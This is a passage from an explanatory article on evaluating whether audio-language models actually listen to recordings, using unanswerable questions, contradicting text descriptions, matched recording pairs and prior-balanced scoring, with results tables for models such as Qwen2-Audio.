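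High scores are ambiguous too. Kuan and Lee apparently add "None of the above" only to the altered questions, where it is always right, so a model that chose it whenever it appeared would score 100% without listening. Including the option in every question, and making it right only some of the time, would prevent this. The counting rule can also leave very few questions to score. LTU, an early model, has one of the best scores on missing answers (61.1%), but it got only 5.0% of the original animal questions right, and its percentages are consistent with being scored on just 18 questions.

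Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, avoid the telltale option by asking for free-form answers about spoken passages. They compared Qwen2-Audio with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B, and told both that they could say they didn't know. The table shows how often each system answered when the recording didn't contain the answer.

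| Questions | Voice | Qwen2-Audio | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 written by a language model | Synthetic | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| 235 written by people | Human | 69.8% | 67.7% |
| 126 written by people | Synthetic | 78.6% | 11.1% |
| The same 126 | Human | 72.2% | 65.9% |

The first row suggests that the words contain enough information to recognise an unanswerable question, and that Qwen2-Audio fails to use it. Qwen2-Audio also refused to answer 61.7% of the answerable questions in that set, compared with 6.7% for the cascade. The cascade's advantage disappears with human-written questions and human voices.

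The last two rows use the same questions and differ only in voice. The cascade did much worse with human voices, while Qwen2-Audio's rate didn't change significantly. Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the difference to speech recognition, because Whisper made more errors on the human voices. It isn't obvious why a misheard name would make a text model more likely to answer. Still, a benchmark that used only synthetic voices would have supported the wrong conclusion about these two systems.

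### Text that contradicts the recording

Another approach is to give the model a false description of the sound. In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2023 to 2025. They paired recordings with true, false and unrelated descriptions, and warned the models that the text "may be accurate, inaccurate, or irrelevant". GPT-4o wrote the true and false descriptions from the questions and their answers, so a false description contradicts the right answer.

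| Model and task | No description | True | False | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, questions from Clotho-AQA | 87.5% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 75.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 2, questions from Clotho-AQA | 68.0% | 90.4% | 35.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio, coughs, laughs and similar sounds | 85.4% | 99.8% | 11.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio, emotion in speech | 41.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% |

Qwen2-Audio answered 87.5% of the first set correctly from the recordings, so an inability to recognize the sounds can't explain its 1.5% accuracy with false descriptions. It followed the text even though the prompt included a warning. The test therefore measures whether a model relies on the recording or the text when they disagree. Relying on false text is a different weakness from guessing based on an ordinary question, which contains no statement about the sound.

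A high score with false descriptions would be better evidence of listening if the model couldn't tell which descriptions were false. On yes-or-no questions, a model that knew a description was false could give the opposite of the answer it implied. Averaging the scores for true and false descriptions avoids this problem, because a model that always follows the description would average 50%, and so would one that always gives the opposite answer. On the Clotho-AQA questions, Qwen2-Audio averages 50.8% and Audio Flamingo 2 averages 62.9%. Audio Flamingo 2 scored lower than Qwen2-Audio with the recordings alone, but made more use of them when it also had a description.

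*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) reports a similar preference for text in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox across most of the eight languages it tested.

### The same question with two recordings

A matched design keeps the text the same and changes the sound. Suppose the question is "Is a dog barking?" The right answer is "yes" for a recording of traffic and a barking dog, and "no" for a recording of the same traffic without the dog.

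| How the model answers | Questions right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% |
| Always "no" | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Hears whether the dog is there | 100% | 100% |

A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. A fixed guess based on the text is the same for both recordings, so it is wrong for one of them. If a model detects the difference in a share *h* of the pairs and otherwise gives a fixed answer, it gets *h* of the pairs and *h* + (1 − *h*)/2 of the questions right. Such a model with 60% of the questions right would get only 20% of the pairs right.

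The idea comes from research on images. According to *AUDITA*, the dataset VQA v2 paired each question with two similar pictures that lead to different answers.

Balancing the answers across a whole benchmark is a weaker remedy. For MUSIC-AVQA, from 2022, crowd workers used templates to write questions about videos of musical performances. For some templates, one answer was far more common than the others, so a model could do well by repeating it. MUSIC-AVQA v2.0 added videos and questions to even out the answers, and aimed for about as many "yes" as "no" answers in each question category.

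Balancing the "yes" and "no" answers stops a model from gaining an advantage by always answering "yes", but some clues can remain. If "yes" is right for 80% of the questions about violins and 20% of those about tubas, the answers may be balanced overall, but a model can still score 80% by using only the instrument's name. A model may also see in the videos which instrument is playing, without hearing it.

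#### Adding and removing sounds

Kuan and Lee (2024), in *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?*, made matched pairs of recordings by mixing sounds together and leaving one out of the second version. Qwen2-Audio correctly answered 54.4% of the questions about whether a sound was present, but it was right about both recordings in only 3.8% of the pairs. It said "yes" to 92.2% of the questions. Kuan and Lee also paired recordings that had the same two sounds in opposite orders and asked whether one sound came before the other. Qwen2-Audio got 50.0% of these questions and 0.4% of the pairs right, almost exactly what a model that always says "yes" would get.

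Asking the model to describe the recording before answering raised its pair score for the presence of a sound to 25.2%. That is no better than random guessing, but the increase shows that the model usually answered without making full use of what it could hear.

However, pair scores can be too harsh on a model that detects the difference between two recordings but answers "yes" too readily. It may assign a bark a much higher probability in the first recording than in the second and still answer "yes" to both.

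Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, separate these two problems. They tested eight open LALMs, including Qwen3-Omni, on 3,456 mixtures of two or three everyday sounds. For each mixture they asked whether a certain sound was present, then removed that sound or one of the others and asked again. Instead of reading the model's reply, they compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers:

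*M* = log *p*(present) − log *p*(absent)

A positive *M* counts as "present". This also avoids the problem of refusals, because the model always gives both answers some probability.

The models correctly answered "present" 18,911 times, and in 27.3% of these cases they still answered "present" after the sound was removed. But in about four fifths of these errors, every recording with the sound had a higher *M* than the one without it. A stricter cut-off for answering "present" would have corrected those errors without any improvement in hearing.

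In 6.3% of the correct answers, the model was more confident that it heard the sound when that sound was absent than when it was the only sound, so no cut-off could have helped. For example, Qwen3-Omni correctly reported a creaking door in a mixture with footsteps, with an *M* of 3.63. *M* was 2.87 for the footsteps alone, but only 0.88 for the creaking door alone.

Such failures rose from 4.9% to 8.4% as the sound in question became quieter relative to the others. They are still much rarer than they would be if the models didn't use the audio. If *M* were unrelated to the sound, the recording without it would have the lowest *M* only a third of the time with three versions of a mixture, and a quarter of the time with four. These models evidently detect familiar sounds in short mixtures, even though they report them too readily.

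The same approach works for speech. In 47% of the comparisons in *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), both recordings contain the same words, so a transcript can't help the model judge which one better fits a given speaking style, age, gender, speed or emphasis.

#### When there is only one recording

Matched recordings of real music are difficult to make, because changing one instrument may change much else. Cheng and Lerch therefore also used a statistical correction in their tests with swapped captions. They split the caption pairs into two groups by whether Qwen2-Audio chose correctly without audio, measured its accuracy with audio on each group, and averaged the two results to get what they call prior-balanced accuracy.

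The correction lowers Qwen2-Audio's score from 69% to 65% on questions about which instrument enters first, and from 72% to 64% on questions about melody and accompaniment. A model that always repeated the choice it makes without audio would score 100% in one half and 0% in the other, for an average of 50%.

The correction assumes that the blind test measures the text prior accurately, but it may not, because Cheng and Lerch had to use a different prompt without the audio. Suppose a model chooses captions from their text alone and is right 70% of the time. If the blind test identifies the model's choice in only 80% of the pairs, the model will score about 90% in one half and 37% in the other. Its prior-balanced accuracy will be 64%, which would wrongly suggest that it used the recording.

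Qwen2-Audio's near-chance score of 53.7% on the mirrored mixes, where the same two instruments enter in opposite orders, suggests that this may have happened. However, the artificial muting could also have made those mixes harder.

Cheng and Lerch gave the same tests to four models that don't generate text. These models convert a recording and a caption into vectors and measure how similar the vectors are. Developers of music generators use one such measure, the CLAP score, to check whether the music matches the prompt. The four models' average accuracies ranged from 43.1% to 51.9% on the original recordings and from 49.7% to 53.8% on the mirrored mixes, where guessing gives 50%.

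CLAP's weakness begins with how it represents text. In a caption about a guitar and a piano, swapping "distorted" and "clean" between the instruments changed the caption's vector less than replacing words with synonyms did, although only the swap changes the meaning. A music generator that distorted the wrong instrument could therefore get nearly the same CLAP score as one that followed the prompt.
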